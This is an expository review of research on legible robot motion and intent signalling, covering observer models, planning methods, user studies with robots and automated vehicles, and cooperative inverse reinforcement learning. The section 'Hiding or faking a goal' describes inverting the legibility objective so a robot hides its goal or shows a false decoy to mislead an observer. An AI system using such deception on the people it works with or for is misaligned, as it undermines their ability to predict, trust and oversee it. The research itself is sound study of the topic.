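The workshop robot and the person are each trying to infer where the other is going. To make its own goal easier to infer, the robot can model the person as an observer who infers goals by Bayes' rule. It then works out how probable its real goal would seem to that observer after each possible action, and chooses actions that raise this probability early.

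In *Expressing and Recognizing Intentions*, Persiani (2022) calls recognising a goal first-order reasoning, because the robot only has to estimate what the person wants. Expressing a goal takes second-order reasoning, because the robot has to estimate what the person thinks the robot's goal is, and the person may have a poor understanding of how the robot works.

### Legible and predictable motion

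In 2013, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa argued that legibility and predictability are different properties of robot motion. Motion is legible if it lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. Roboticists had previously assumed that if a robot moved as people expected, its goal would be clear. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) illustrate the difference with handwriting. People write neatly for others, but a friend who opened their diary would expect the usual scrawl.

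In symbols, the two properties reverse the same conditional probability:

- Legible motion maximises P(goal | motion).
- Predictable motion maximises P(motion | goal).

The most predictable path minimises whatever the observer expects the robot to minimise, such as distance. Legibility also depends on the other goals the robot might have. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot can raise the probability an observer assigns to its goal by moving efficiently towards it, or by moving in a way that would be inefficient for every other goal.

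Sometimes a robot's most direct path is also the one that shows its goal most clearly. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, give the example of a corridor with a goal at each end, where the direct path to one end makes no sense for the other. The direct path is also the clearest when the goal lies between two others, because exaggerating the motion to either side would point to a neighbouring goal.

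To score a whole path, Dragan and her colleagues average the probability of the true goal g* over time, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = Σ over t of f(t) × P(g* | path up to t) / Σ over t of f(t), with f(t) = T − t

Here T is the duration of the path. For continuous motion, integrals replace the sums.

Suppose the robot is at (0, 0) and going to the workbench at (−4, 6), but as far as the person knows, it could also be going to the door at (4, 6). There are 210 shortest paths to the workbench, each ten steps long and so equally predictable. If the robot goes straight ahead first, the two goals still have a probability of 50% each after four steps. If it goes left first and β is 1, the workbench has a probability of 88% after one step and over 99% after four. Over the whole walk, going left first scores 0.97 and going ahead first scores 0.56. The robot can therefore be more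 legible here without taking a longer or less predictable path.

### The cost of exaggeration

A robot that can move in any direction has only one shortest path to its goal, so it must take a detour to be more legible. The straight line to the workbench is 7.2 units long. A path that goes straight to (−4, 3) and then straight to the workbench is 8 units long, or 11% longer. After two units of travel, an observer would give the workbench a probability of 88% on the detour, compared with 82% on the straight line. By then, the detour has added 0.16 units to the shortest possible trip to the workbench, but it has added 2.16 units to the shortest possible trip to the door, compared with 1.49 on the straight line.

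Each further increase in the detour helps less. Going left all the way to (−4, 0) before turning makes the path 39% longer but raises the probability of the intended goal after two units of travel to only 90%. Exaggeration is more useful when the goals are close together. If they were at (−1, 6) and (1, 6), the straight line would give the intended goal a probability of only 54% after two units.

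Dragan and Srinivasa find legible paths by starting with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusting its points to raise the legibility score. The resulting path curves away from the wrong goal, much as animators exaggerate a movement to make it readable, although nobody programmed the robot to exaggerate. The method can stop at a path that small adjustments can't improve, even though a better one exists. It may also bring the robot closer to an obstacle than people expect if that makes its goal clearer.

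Without a limit, the adjustments may never stop. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that with two goals and a cost based on squared speed, the score always rises as the path moves further away from the wrong goal. The grid example has the same weakness. If the robot goes 12 squares left instead of four, the workbench's posterior probability is still over 99%, because the extra squares take the robot away from both goals equally. A person would probably think it was going somewhere else or had broken down. If the list of goals also includes "somewhere else", again with a prior of 10%, that goal has a probability of about 82% by the fourth square of overshoot.

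Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, dealt with this by limiting the cost of the path:

maximise legibility(path) subject to C(path) ≤ B

The paths within the limit B are called a "trust region" because the model of the observer is reliable only for paths that aren't too strange. The limit keeps the robot away from paths where the model is likely to be wrong, but it doesn't correct the model. Someone still has to find a suitable B by testing paths on people.

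### The original studies

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa tested whether legibility and predictability differ for human observers. They recruited 432 people online and showed them slowed-down videos of a simulated dot, the hand of a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human hand moving towards one of two objects that stood close together. The human's head was out of the frame so that viewers could not follow their gaze. Each mover had a direct path and an exaggerated one.

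Some participants drew the path they expected, then watched a video and rated how well it matched from 1 to 7. The direct paths averaged 0.8 points higher than the exaggerated ones. Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earned more points for earlier correct answers. The exaggerated paths averaged 6.75 points and the direct ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Both differences between the path types were statistically significant but small, each accounting for about 2% of the variation in the answers.

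HERB's direct reach matched expectations no better than its exaggerated one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and got five different paths. One person thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp from above. The assumed cost function, which favours direct motion, was wrong for these observers. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that the robot could learn the right cost function from the observer's demonstrations, which would make IRL a step in planning legible motion.

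A later study tested the limit on cost, using 297 people's responses to seven versions of the dot's path. One was the most predictable path, and the others had limits from 10 to 320. Early correct answers became more common as the limit rose to 40, then levelled off. The effect was much larger than in the original study and accounted for about 20% of the variation.

The researchers expected scores to fall at the highest limits, but most people stopped the most exaggerated path almost immediately, before they saw its strange middle part. In a follow-up, 90 people had to watch the first half of a path before answering. They were more confident and more often right with a limit of 40 than with the predictable path or a limit of 320. Those who saw the path with a limit of 320 were also more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal. These results support having a limit, but the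 value of 40 applies only to this dot and these two goals.

### Planning with the observer's belief in the state

A robot that stacks blocks or delivers parcels can show its goal by choosing which action to take first, though not by bending a path. In *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018) treat this as a planning problem in which the state includes both the physical situation and the observer's belief. Each action changes the physical situation, for example by moving a block, and also changes the probability the observer gives to each goal. A goal-recognition program predicts the change in these probabilities. The researchers call this program, together with the prior probabilities of the goals, an "observer stereotype".

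The planner looks for actions that keep the observer's belief as close as possible, on average, to certainty about the true goal. It stops when

P(true goal) ≥ 1/n + P(most probable other goal)

where n is the number of goals. With two goals, the true one needs a probability of at least 75%, so a single step left on the grid is enough. An ordinary planner can then complete the task.

Until that point, the robot may make no progress at all. In one example, it has to spell "BASH" with lettered blocks, while the observer thinks the word could also be "HABS". The most efficient first move for both words is to put the H on the table, so the observer couldn't learn from it which word the robot is spelling. The robot picks up the S instead, because that is an efficient first move only for "BASH". MacNally and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which an adult repeatedly bumped into a closed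 cupboard until a toddler understood that the adult wanted to put something inside.

The tests compared the planner with LAMA, a standard planner that ignores the observer, in nine domains by the number of actions each needed to meet the stopping condition. When the simulated observer used Ramírez and Geffner's probabilistic method, transparent planning took 15 to 56% fewer actions than LAMA. This test favoured transparent planning because the planner used an approximation of the same method to predict the observer's belief.

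With an observer who instead counted landmarks, transparent planning was about as fast as LAMA in five domains and 34 to 92% slower in the other four. Transparent planning tended to postpone landmarks, especially those shared by several goals, while LAMA looks for them. An action that is informative to one observer can therefore confuse another. MacNally and colleagues did not test human observers.

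### Teaching a whole reward function by example

A passenger in a self-driving car usually knows where it is going, but may not know whether it will brake or speed up when another car is in the way. Showing this means conveying the car's reward function. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, do this by choosing the situations in which people watch the car. The car always drives in the way that is best under its true reward weights w*, and the method looks for situations E₁ to Eₙ that maximise

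P(w* | the car's behaviour in E₁, …, Eₙ)

An observer can learn more about a delivery robot's preferences from two well-chosen trips than from weeks of ordinary deliveries. Suppose the robot counts a hill as three extra minutes of travel. An observer can't learn this by watching it on a street with no alternative route. If the robot chooses a flat route that takes two minutes longer than a hilly one, the observer can infer that it counts a hill as at least two minutes. If it then chooses a hill over a flat route that takes four minutes longer, the observer can infer that it counts a hill as at most four.

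How much people learn from an example depends on how they infer rewards. A perfect observer would reject any reward under which the car's exact path was not optimal. In the driving simulator, each set of reward weights gave a slightly different path, so one example would have taught such an observer the exact weights. People can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues tried several models of imperfect observers, who tolerate paths that earn nearly the best reward, look similar to the optimal path on the road, or follow the same general strategy, such as merging in front of another car.

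The researchers recruited 191 people for the main study and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. After watching the chosen examples, participants saw six new situations and picked which of four paths the car would take. Their score was their confidence from 1 to 7, counted as negative if they were wrong. Participants did best with examples chosen using a model in which people reject a reward only if it would produce a visibly different path. These examples led to significantly higher scores than the single example chosen for a perfect observer (p = 0.025). This comparison probably overstates the advantage, because the researchers selected the model after it had done best in the same data. The model based on nearly equal rewards, which includes the maximum entropy formula as a special case, tended to do worst.

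Carefully chosen examples did not do significantly better than examples from random situations (p = 0.23). People also tended to overgeneralise. Those who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, did worse on tests of merging behind than people who had seen neither. Huang and colleagues then added examples until every strategy was represented. The chosen examples then did significantly better than the random ones, but only just (p = 0.049, not corrected for multiple comparisons). Random examples that covered every strategy were not significantly better than ordinary random ones.

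Inferring the car's reward should have helped people work out when it would switch strategies. They overgeneralised instead, which suggests that they were partly copying what they saw. Huang and colleagues propose that people may learn the car's policy directly, or first guess its strategy and then fill in the details. If so, a teacher needs to show when each behaviour occurs, even if an ideal observer could work this out from fewer examples.

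### Goals stated as logical conditions

Some goals are rules about a whole course of action. *Inferring and Conveying Intentionality* (Jha and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of a robot on a grid that has to reach a charging tile without ever touching lava. If it steps in water, it must also visit a drying tile before it charges. Whether charging is allowed depends on what happened earlier, so a reward based only on the robot's current square and action can't express the rule. Adding "wet or dry" to the state would fix this, but the modeller would have to know in advance that wetness mattered.

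Jha and Rushby write goals in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "once", "since" and "always so far". Their method searches for the rule that the demonstrations satisfy much more often than random movements would. In a grid example, it found the full rule in about 95 seconds after checking 172 candidates, although some demonstrations were noisy. The result is a logical statement, so a planner can combine it with other rules using "and". Adding two numerical rewards instead might let a high score on one task make up for breaking a rule in the other.

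To convey a rule, the teacher has to notice what the learner has missed. Suppose none of the demonstrations go through water, so the learner infers only that the robot should avoid lava and reach the charger. The learner also considers other rules that fit almost as well, and acts out one of them by going through water and then straight to the charger. The teacher applies the same inference method to this path, finds the misunderstanding, and responds with demonstrations that include the drying tile. The exchange works only because both machines infer rules in the same way and each knows that the other does. A person would probably find it easier to tell the learner that the robot must dry off before charging.

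### What to convey, and to whom

Someone meeting a robot in a corridor can see roughly where it is going but needs to know whether it will pass on the left or the right. Goyal and colleagues therefore use the same formulas with the two passing sides as the candidate goals. They compare this approach with showing the destination, in trials where people walk past a robot.

In shared control, a robot helps someone steer an arm or a wheelchair and has no goal of its own. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes that the robot's motion should show which goal it has inferred for the user. The robot also takes more or less control depending on how confident it is in that inference. If the inference is wrong, the user can see this and correct it before, for example, the arm reaches the wrong cup.

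The robot also needs a model of the observer's attention and knowledge. Goyal and colleagues represent distraction with a parameter that works like the inverse of β. If the observer is on the phone and β falls from 1 to 0.25, the robot must take four steps to the left before the observer assigns an 88% probability to the workbench being its goal, a level an attentive observer would reach after one step.

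The observer may also have a different map from the robot's. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes a scout robot searching a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows its position on a screen. The robot can detect obstacles that the commander's map doesn't show. If it goes around one, the commander may think it is heading for another room. The robot therefore has to use the commander's map to judge how legible a path is, and its own map to judge how much effort the path takes. In this example, the most legible path goes over some of the obstacles, which takes more effort but looks purposeful on the screen.

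Exaggerating a path doesn't help if the observer can't see it. In a simulation by Yammanuru and colleagues, the observer saw only part of the floor. The path that would have been most legible to someone with a full view lay mostly outside that part, so the direct path was more informative. A planner that took the observer's view into account had a slightly higher legibility score than the direct path, 0.452 against 0.440.

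### How much efficiency to give up

Persiani and Hellström measured the trade-off between legibility and efficiency in nine planning domains. Their method uses a standard planner to generate up to 200 different plans that reach the true goal, then chooses the one with the highest average legibility minus a penalty γ for each action. The table compares the chosen plan with the shortest one in four domains where the simulated observer saw every action.

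| Task | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 1.58 times | 1.30 times | 1.16 times | 1.08 times |
| Parcel deliveries | 3.08 times | 3.21 times | 1.43 times | 1.17 times |
| Block stacking | 2.44 times | 6.24 times | 1.24 times | 2.54 times |
| Grid navigation | 1.03 times | 1.35 times | 1.00 times | 1.22 times |

In block stacking and parcel delivery, much of the extra length of plans made without a penalty comes from repeating loops of actions, which can keep raising the score. With a small penalty, the parcel plans are much shorter but still 43% more legible than the shortest plan. With γ at 0.1, the chosen plans were hardly any longer or more legible than the shortest ones.

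The right penalty depends on how the observer will use the information. A two-step detour that settles who goes where is worth taking if the person and the robot are about to collide, but there is no reason to take it if nobody is nearby. The score counts a rise in the observer's confidence from 50% to 60% and a rise from 89% to 99% equally if they happen at the same time, but a person who waits until they are 90% sure before moving would benefit only from the second.

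### Hiding or faking a goal

A planner can use the same mathematics to make a goal harder to infer. Yammanuru and colleagues define illegibility by replacing P(g* | path) in the legibility score with 1 − P(g* | path). The two scores add up to 1, so a planner can reduce legibility by changing the sign of its objective. A robot can keep several goals equally likely, which Masters and Sardina call "hiding the true", or make a decoy look like the real goal, which they call "showing the false".

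On the grid, a robot going to the workbench can hide its goal without walking any further. If it walks six squares straight ahead before turning left, the person's probability for the workbench stays at 50% for six of the robot's ten steps. The robot can also deceive the person by taking one step right, then six ahead and five left. The person then gives the door a probability of 88% for the first seven steps, and the path is only two steps longer.

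A robot may also have to inform one observer and mislead another. Yammanuru and colleagues simulated a friendly observer and a hostile one whose views of the floor partly overlapped. Their planner found a path that stayed entirely out of the hostile observer's view and was more legible to the friendly observer than the straight line, with a legibility score of 0.54 instead of 0.44. A decoy path was just as legible to the friendly observer but gave the hostile one some information.

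These calculations assume the observer doesn't suspect the robot of deception. An observer who has seen the same trick several times may learn to recognise it, and Yammanuru and colleagues suggest that the robot would then have to change its decoys or switch strategies. An observer who suspects deception may also stop trusting movements the robot meant to be helpful.

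## What user studies show about machines that convey intent

A planner can calculate how legible a path is to a simulated observer. A real person also has to notice the signal, understand it and act on it in time. Researchers therefore measure success in several ways:

- Goal inference: how early people work out what the machine will do, and how often they are right.
- Coordination: how soon they start the action that fits the machine's.
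- Movement: how smoothly they walk near the machine, often measured by their average acceleration.
- Task time: how long the whole job takes.
- Impressions: how much effort the job took, and how competent, comfortable or trustworthy the machine seemed.

A robot's signal can improve one measure and leave the others unchanged. People who guess a robot's goal sooner don't always finish the job sooner, and people who walk more smoothly past a robot don't always rate it more highly.

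### Watching a robot and working with one

The original legibility studies measured goal inference in people watching videos. These viewers had a clear picture and nothing else to do, were prompted by a question to look for a goal, and couldn't affect what happened. Goyal and colleagues point out that a pedestrian both watches the robot and responds to it, so each keeps changing the situation for the other.

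*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) compares results from nearly the same test on video and with a real robot. A wheeled robot signalled five messages, for example that it was about to turn or that something had gone wrong, and people picked the meaning of each from six options. The 97 people who took the test online averaged 65% correct, while the 139 visitors who took it at a science museum in Munich averaged 35%.

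The difference may be due to viewing conditions rather than the robot's physical presence. Online viewers could replay the videos, while museum visitors watched in groups of 5 to 30, from various angles and with more noise. Either way, a robot at work will meet people in conditions more like the museum's, so a score from a video study is probably too optimistic.

### Making tea with a robot

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested legible motion by having eighteen people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. The researchers compared an exaggerated, legible reach and a direct, predictable one with "functional" motion, which reached the cup without hitting anything but took no account of the observer.

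All the robot's reaches took the same time. The main test was an order in which two possible cups stood close together, far from the robot. Coordination time was measured from the start of the robot's movement until the person named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. It was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were quicker with legible motion. Coordination took by far the longest with functional motion, but the researchers had generated several functional paths and picked the least legible, so this result represents a bad case.

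The time to complete the whole order did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion (p = 0.27). Some people guessed the cup early, then looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had gained. However, 15 of the 18 participants finished sooner with legible motion. If the motion made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time, so legible motion probably saved a little time that the researchers' test was too weak to detect.

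When the cups stood far apart, legible motion gave no advantage because the direct reach was already clear. Ratings of trust, fluency and safety did not differ significantly between legible and direct motion, although 12 people preferred the legible version overall.

Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, and some described the direct reach as inefficient. Their ratings of legibility and predictability correlated at 0.91. In an online follow-up, 16 people who only had to say which motion they expected chose the direct reach about 70% of the time. The people making tea seem to have decided afterwards that they had expected the motion that was easy to work with. A questionnaire given after a shared task is therefore a poor way to distinguish the two properties.

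### Passing a robot in a hallway

Goyal and colleagues built a hallway two metres wide to compare a robot signalling its destination with a robot signalling which side it will pass on. Their 45 participants, whose average age was 22, walked from end to end putting stickers on easels while a robot came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot and made six trips with each.

One version signalled its destination, another signalled nothing, and a third signalled a passing side chosen at random. The remaining two adapted the side to the person. One predicted which side the person would take and moved to the opposite side. The other, called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever way of passing was already emerging.

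| What the robot signalled | Competence (1–9) | Discomfort (1–9) | Passing settled before closest point | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side, Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Side, opposite to the person's | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Side, random | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

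The fourth column shows how early the two were on courses that would keep their centres at least 0.8 metres apart.

Participants rated the two adaptive versions as significantly more competent than the other three. The version that signalled its destination caused more mental and physical effort and more frustration than the adaptive ones, and people changed their walking speed most abruptly with it. They did not rate it significantly less competent than the robot that signalled nothing. Participants already knew that the robot was going to the far end, so the signal gave them no new information. Several complained that the robot ignored them or took the path they were on.

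Goyal's group asked people whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going. Their answers did not differ significantly between versions, possibly because the destination was obvious in all of them. The researchers added the measures in the last two columns after seeing the data, so those results need confirming in a new study.

Settling the passage early doesn't prove that the person understood the robot, because the robot can widen the gap by moving aside even if the person never notices. The random-side version gives the best evidence that the signal itself helped. It ignored the person's preference and often broke the local habit of passing on a particular side, but people still settled the passage almost a second earlier than with no signal and changed speed less abruptly.

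However, that version was rated no more competent than the silent robot. Ratings improved only when the robot also adapted to the person, and no version adapted without signalling. The higher ratings could therefore come more from the adapting than from the signalling.

### Walkers with something else on their minds

In a follow-up, another 45 people did the sticker task while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. Goyal and colleagues expected legible motion to help these people more, because they had less attention to spare for avoiding the robot.

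People's ratings of the two adaptive robots and the silent one did not differ significantly, but their movements did. They changed speed less abruptly near the Social Momentum robot than near the silent one, and settled how they would pass it 2.35 seconds before the closest point, compared with 0.81 seconds for the silent robot. The signal seems to have affected how people walked without affecting what they thought of the robot.

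The test may have been too easy to show a larger benefit. People found the task more demanding than just walking, but 91% answered every question correctly. The robot moved at 0.33 metres per second, about a third of the participants' walking speed, so they had time to look away from it. The undistracted group came from the earlier study, so the comparison is between different people, which makes a modest difference harder to detect.

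### Moving to suggest a different plan

A robot can also use its movement to change what the person does. In *Visual Proactivity*, Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to carry an object to one of four meeting points and hand it to a robot. When the person headed for a point far from the robot, the robot moved partly towards a nearer one to suggest meeting there.

In 54% of the trials that the researchers assigned to the two nearer points, people started towards a farther point, then switched without the robot saying anything. In another 30% the robot gave way, and in the remaining 16% it slowed down and asked. People also said this robot influenced their decisions more than versions that only followed them or predicted their path. But the analysis of switching covered only the robot that made suggestions, so it doesn't show how often people would have switched anyway.

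These trials took 8.3 seconds longer on average, although Bo and colleagues describe the method as improving efficiency. Half of the 14 questions about how effective the robot was showed no significant difference, and the others favoured it on points such as fluency and doing the right thing at the right time. People appear to have liked the suggestions, but the extra time spent following them would matter to a factory that bought the robot to save time.

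### Lights, text and speech

A robot can also announce its intent outright. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 online participants short videos of a four-legged robot that was about to turn, set off, or meet a pedestrian. After each video, participants guessed the robot's next action from six options.

With no signal, participants were correct about 14% of the time, roughly what guessing would give. Body movements, such as leaning into a turn or crouching to give way, raised this to 44%. Lights raised it to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%. Adding a second signal that agreed with a light, a phrase or a text did not improve accuracy.

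The text and speech had a large advantage in this test. They stated the next action in words close to the answer options, and the researchers made the display large enough to read easily in the video. The researchers also hadn't optimised the body movements for legibility. The results therefore show that people can understand intent stated in words, but not how text and speech compare with movements planned to be legible.

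Surprisingly, people were less confident when body movements gave them better information than when they had no signal. Their confidence averaged 4.2 with body movements and 4.7 with no signal, on a scale from 1 to 7. When two signals disagreed, for example when the text indicated a right turn while the body leaned left, people were no less confident than with no signal. People may therefore ignore a contradiction that should make them stop and wait. Trust did not differ significantly between the types of signal.

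In the study that compared online and museum audiences, Schreiter and colleagues tested two sets of signals. One used only a strip of lights on the robot's base, and the other used a small humanoid figure mounted on top, which spoke, gestured and turned its head. The table gives the share of people, across both settings, who chose the intended meaning.

| Message | Figure with speech and gestures | Lights only |
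|---|---|---|
| Wants attention | 85% | 39% |
| About to turn left | 77% | 33% |
| Something has gone wrong | 91% | 77% |
| Path blocked, help needed | 54% | 77% |

The turn light was a sweeping yellow signal based on car indicators, but two thirds of people did not recognise it on a robot. Pulsing red worked much better, presumably because people already associate red with faults. The paper concludes that lights are as effective as the figure for reporting errors, although the figure did better in its results, by 91% to 77%.

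The last row is harder to interpret because more than one answer was reasonable. "An error had occurred" counted as correct, but someone who heard the robot ask for help with an obstacle could reasonably have answered that it wanted attention. When the figure gestured without speaking, only 28% chose the intended answer.

### Crossing in front of an automated vehicle

Pedestrians normally judge what a car will do from how it moves, but a car that slows down may be giving way or just driving cautiously. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that external lights and displays help most when a car's slowing is ambiguous in this way.

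In one study, forty people encountered an automated vehicle in virtual reality as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. A pulsing band of light came on when the vehicle was giving way. In all three roles, the light made people feel safer, trust the vehicle more and find the encounter less mentally demanding. But the light never came on by mistake, so the experiment couldn't show what would happen if people relied on a faulty one.

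The vehicle's movement matters too. *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (idw, 2026), a press release from a German science news service, gives preliminary results from tests with a real shuttle in Chemnitz. How the shuttle braked and where it stopped substantially affected how pedestrians experienced the encounter. Whether they were told that a computer, a driver on board or a remote operator was in control had no significant effect.

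Signals can cause trouble when there are several vehicles. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people aged 20 to 28 cross two lanes of automated vehicles in virtual reality. In each trial, the vehicles in only one lane gave way. Some vehicles displayed an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop"), some displayed their own behaviour ("Braking" or "Driving"), and some had no display.

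| Vehicles with displays | Average wait before crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 s |
| Nearer lane only | 7.6 s (instruction) or 8.9 s (description) |
| Farther lane only | 9.1 s (instruction) or 9.5 s (description) |
| Both lanes | 13.4 to 15.0 s |

A single display shortened pedestrians' wait, but with displays in both lanes they waited longer than with none. The extra waiting may have been sensible, since vehicles in only one lane were stopping. The greater danger is that a pedestrian sees a vehicle in the far lane give way and steps in front of one in the near lane that hasn't stopped. Ye and colleagues found that people were misled mainly by signals from the other lane, and more often by instructions than by descriptions.

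The researchers counted people as misled if they spent less time looking at the vehicles and waiting than was normal without the potentially misleading display. This could include people who had quickly and correctly judged that it was safe to cross. The difference between the two kinds of message still makes sense, because a vehicle can detect that it is braking, but "Walk" also implies that the other lane is safe. People preferred the instructions and crossed sooner with them when only the near lane had a display, so a test with a single vehicle would probably have picked the riskier design.

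People also differ in how much they depend on these signals. In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026), a study of deaf and hard-of-hearing pedestrians, 24 participants said they relied mainly on the vehicle's explicit signals, and three said they relied on its movement alone. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) tested a vehicle that used its display selectively, depending on how its interaction with the pedestrian was going. The display helped some pedestrians interact with the vehicle but may also have distracted them.

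### Choosing a signal for the workshop robot

The most useful intent to signal is the one the person's next decision depends on. Someone waiting for a part needs to know which bench the robot is going to, as the tea makers needed to know which cup was its goal. Someone walking towards the robot needs to know which side to pass on. If the robot also observes which side they prefer, it can choose a signal they are likely to welcome.

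Changing its path is a good way for a robot to signal a side or a goal when the alternatives are close together and the person can see it move. This needs no extra equipment or shared language.

Words are better for things the robot's path can't show, such as a fault or a request to move a pallet. They are also worth adding when the robot slows down and the person can't tell whether it is giving way. The message should describe what the robot is doing ("Stopping") and leave the person to judge whether it is safe to walk, especially if other robots or forklifts are nearby. The robot's movement has to match its message, because people may not become more cautious when the two conflict.

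It is uncertain how far these recommendations apply outside the laboratory. The studies in which people worked with or walked past a robot had 18 to 45 participants. With so few people, a non-significant result may only mean that the effect was too small to detect. Both hallway groups came from a university and had an average age under 25, and the pedestrians who faced two lanes of vehicles were mostly postgraduates. Older people, who may walk more slowly or see less well, could need earlier and larger signals.

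The sessions were also short. In the hallway, people spent about 80 seconds with each version of the robot. A worker who shares a floor with a robot for months could learn what its yellow light means, even though most people don't recognise it at first. The worker might also learn to read its ordinary movements so well that exaggerating them only slows the robot down. Dragan and colleagues asked in 2015 whether legible motion becomes predictable once people get used to it. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people again after weeks of working with the robot.

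## When person and machine each reason about the other

People also change how they act when they know someone is learning from them. An adult showing a child how to tie a shoelace slows down, exaggerates the loops and repeats them, even though this doesn't tie the shoe any faster. An observer who assumes the adult is only trying to tie the shoe has to treat the extra movements as mistakes or as things the adult enjoys.

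In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) distinguish "instrumental" action, which aims to change the world, from "belief-directed" action, which aims to change what an observer thinks. They compare belief-directed action to language. Someone who says "I ate some of the pizza" could have eaten all of it, but a friend will conclude that some is left, because a helpful speaker would otherwise have said "all". An observer can learn from a demonstration in the same way, by considering what the demonstrator could have done but didn't.

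### A game with one shared reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in the plan of watching a person, inferring their reward and adopting it. A robot that adopted the reward of someone making coffee would want coffee itself. Making coffee efficiently while the robot stands by is also a poor way to teach it. They propose a game instead, with these rules:

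- A person and a robot act in the same world, and each sees the state and the other's actions.
- The reward depends on fixed parameters θ, such as the weights on minutes and hills. The person knows θ, and the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value.
- Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R is the robot's.

The person therefore benefits from teaching and the robot benefits from learning, although neither is rewarded directly for it. Later papers call this kind of game an assistance game.

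A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that at least one optimal pair depends only on the current state and the robot's probabilities for θ, so neither player has to remember the whole history. Finding that pair amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP where the decision-maker can't see part of the state.

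### Why an expert performance can be a poor lesson

In the paper's example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. At the start, the robot treats all values of θ as equally likely.

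Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert makes two staples. A robot that expects expert behaviour learns only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to this person, while 50 of each would have been worth 50.

An expert makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, so if the person makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each. The person gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 afterwards.

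For any θ below 0.5, the person loses 1 − 2θ by making one of each and gains 50 − 90(1 − θ), or 90θ − 40. The gain exceeds the loss when θ is above 41/92, about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, about 0.554. A robot that knows this range will still respond to one of each by making 50 of each, so neither player has a reason to change.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested instructive demonstrations on a simulated grid. In the first half of each run, a simulated person steered the robot. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and used maximum entropy IRL's estimate of the reward. An expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive one chose the path with the highest value of

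w · f(path) − η × (distance between f(path) and the feature totals expected under the true weights)²

where w is the true weights, f(path) is the path's feature totals and η sets how much the demonstrator cares about teaching. In one example, this path visited both of the good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen rewards, instructive demonstrations led to significantly better estimates and less lost reward.

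In simulation, teaching worked best when the robot assumed the person was moderately rational. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing. If it assumes perfect behaviour, many different rewards predict the same path, and the person can't show which one is theirs. But the simulated teacher knew which algorithm the robot was using, which few real users would.

### How people show a task

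Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people really teach in this way. Their model of a teacher is close to legibility with the roles swapped, since the probability of a path depends on how strongly it would suggest the true reward to an observer:

P(path | reward, showing) ∝ P(reward | path)^α

Here α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most informative paths.

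In one experiment, 60 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and half for showing a partner where it was. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people took the route that best distinguished the goal from the other two. People showing a partner the goal took that route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people just trying to reach it. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference between the groups, but people showing a partner swerved more, perhaps to make their final turn towards the goal stand out.

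Another 60 people crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them two points. Half of them knew that a partner would use their path to work out which colours were safe. This half visited a wider variety of safe tiles and often went in loops, returning to earlier squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just doing the task. Both groups earned about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty in this game.

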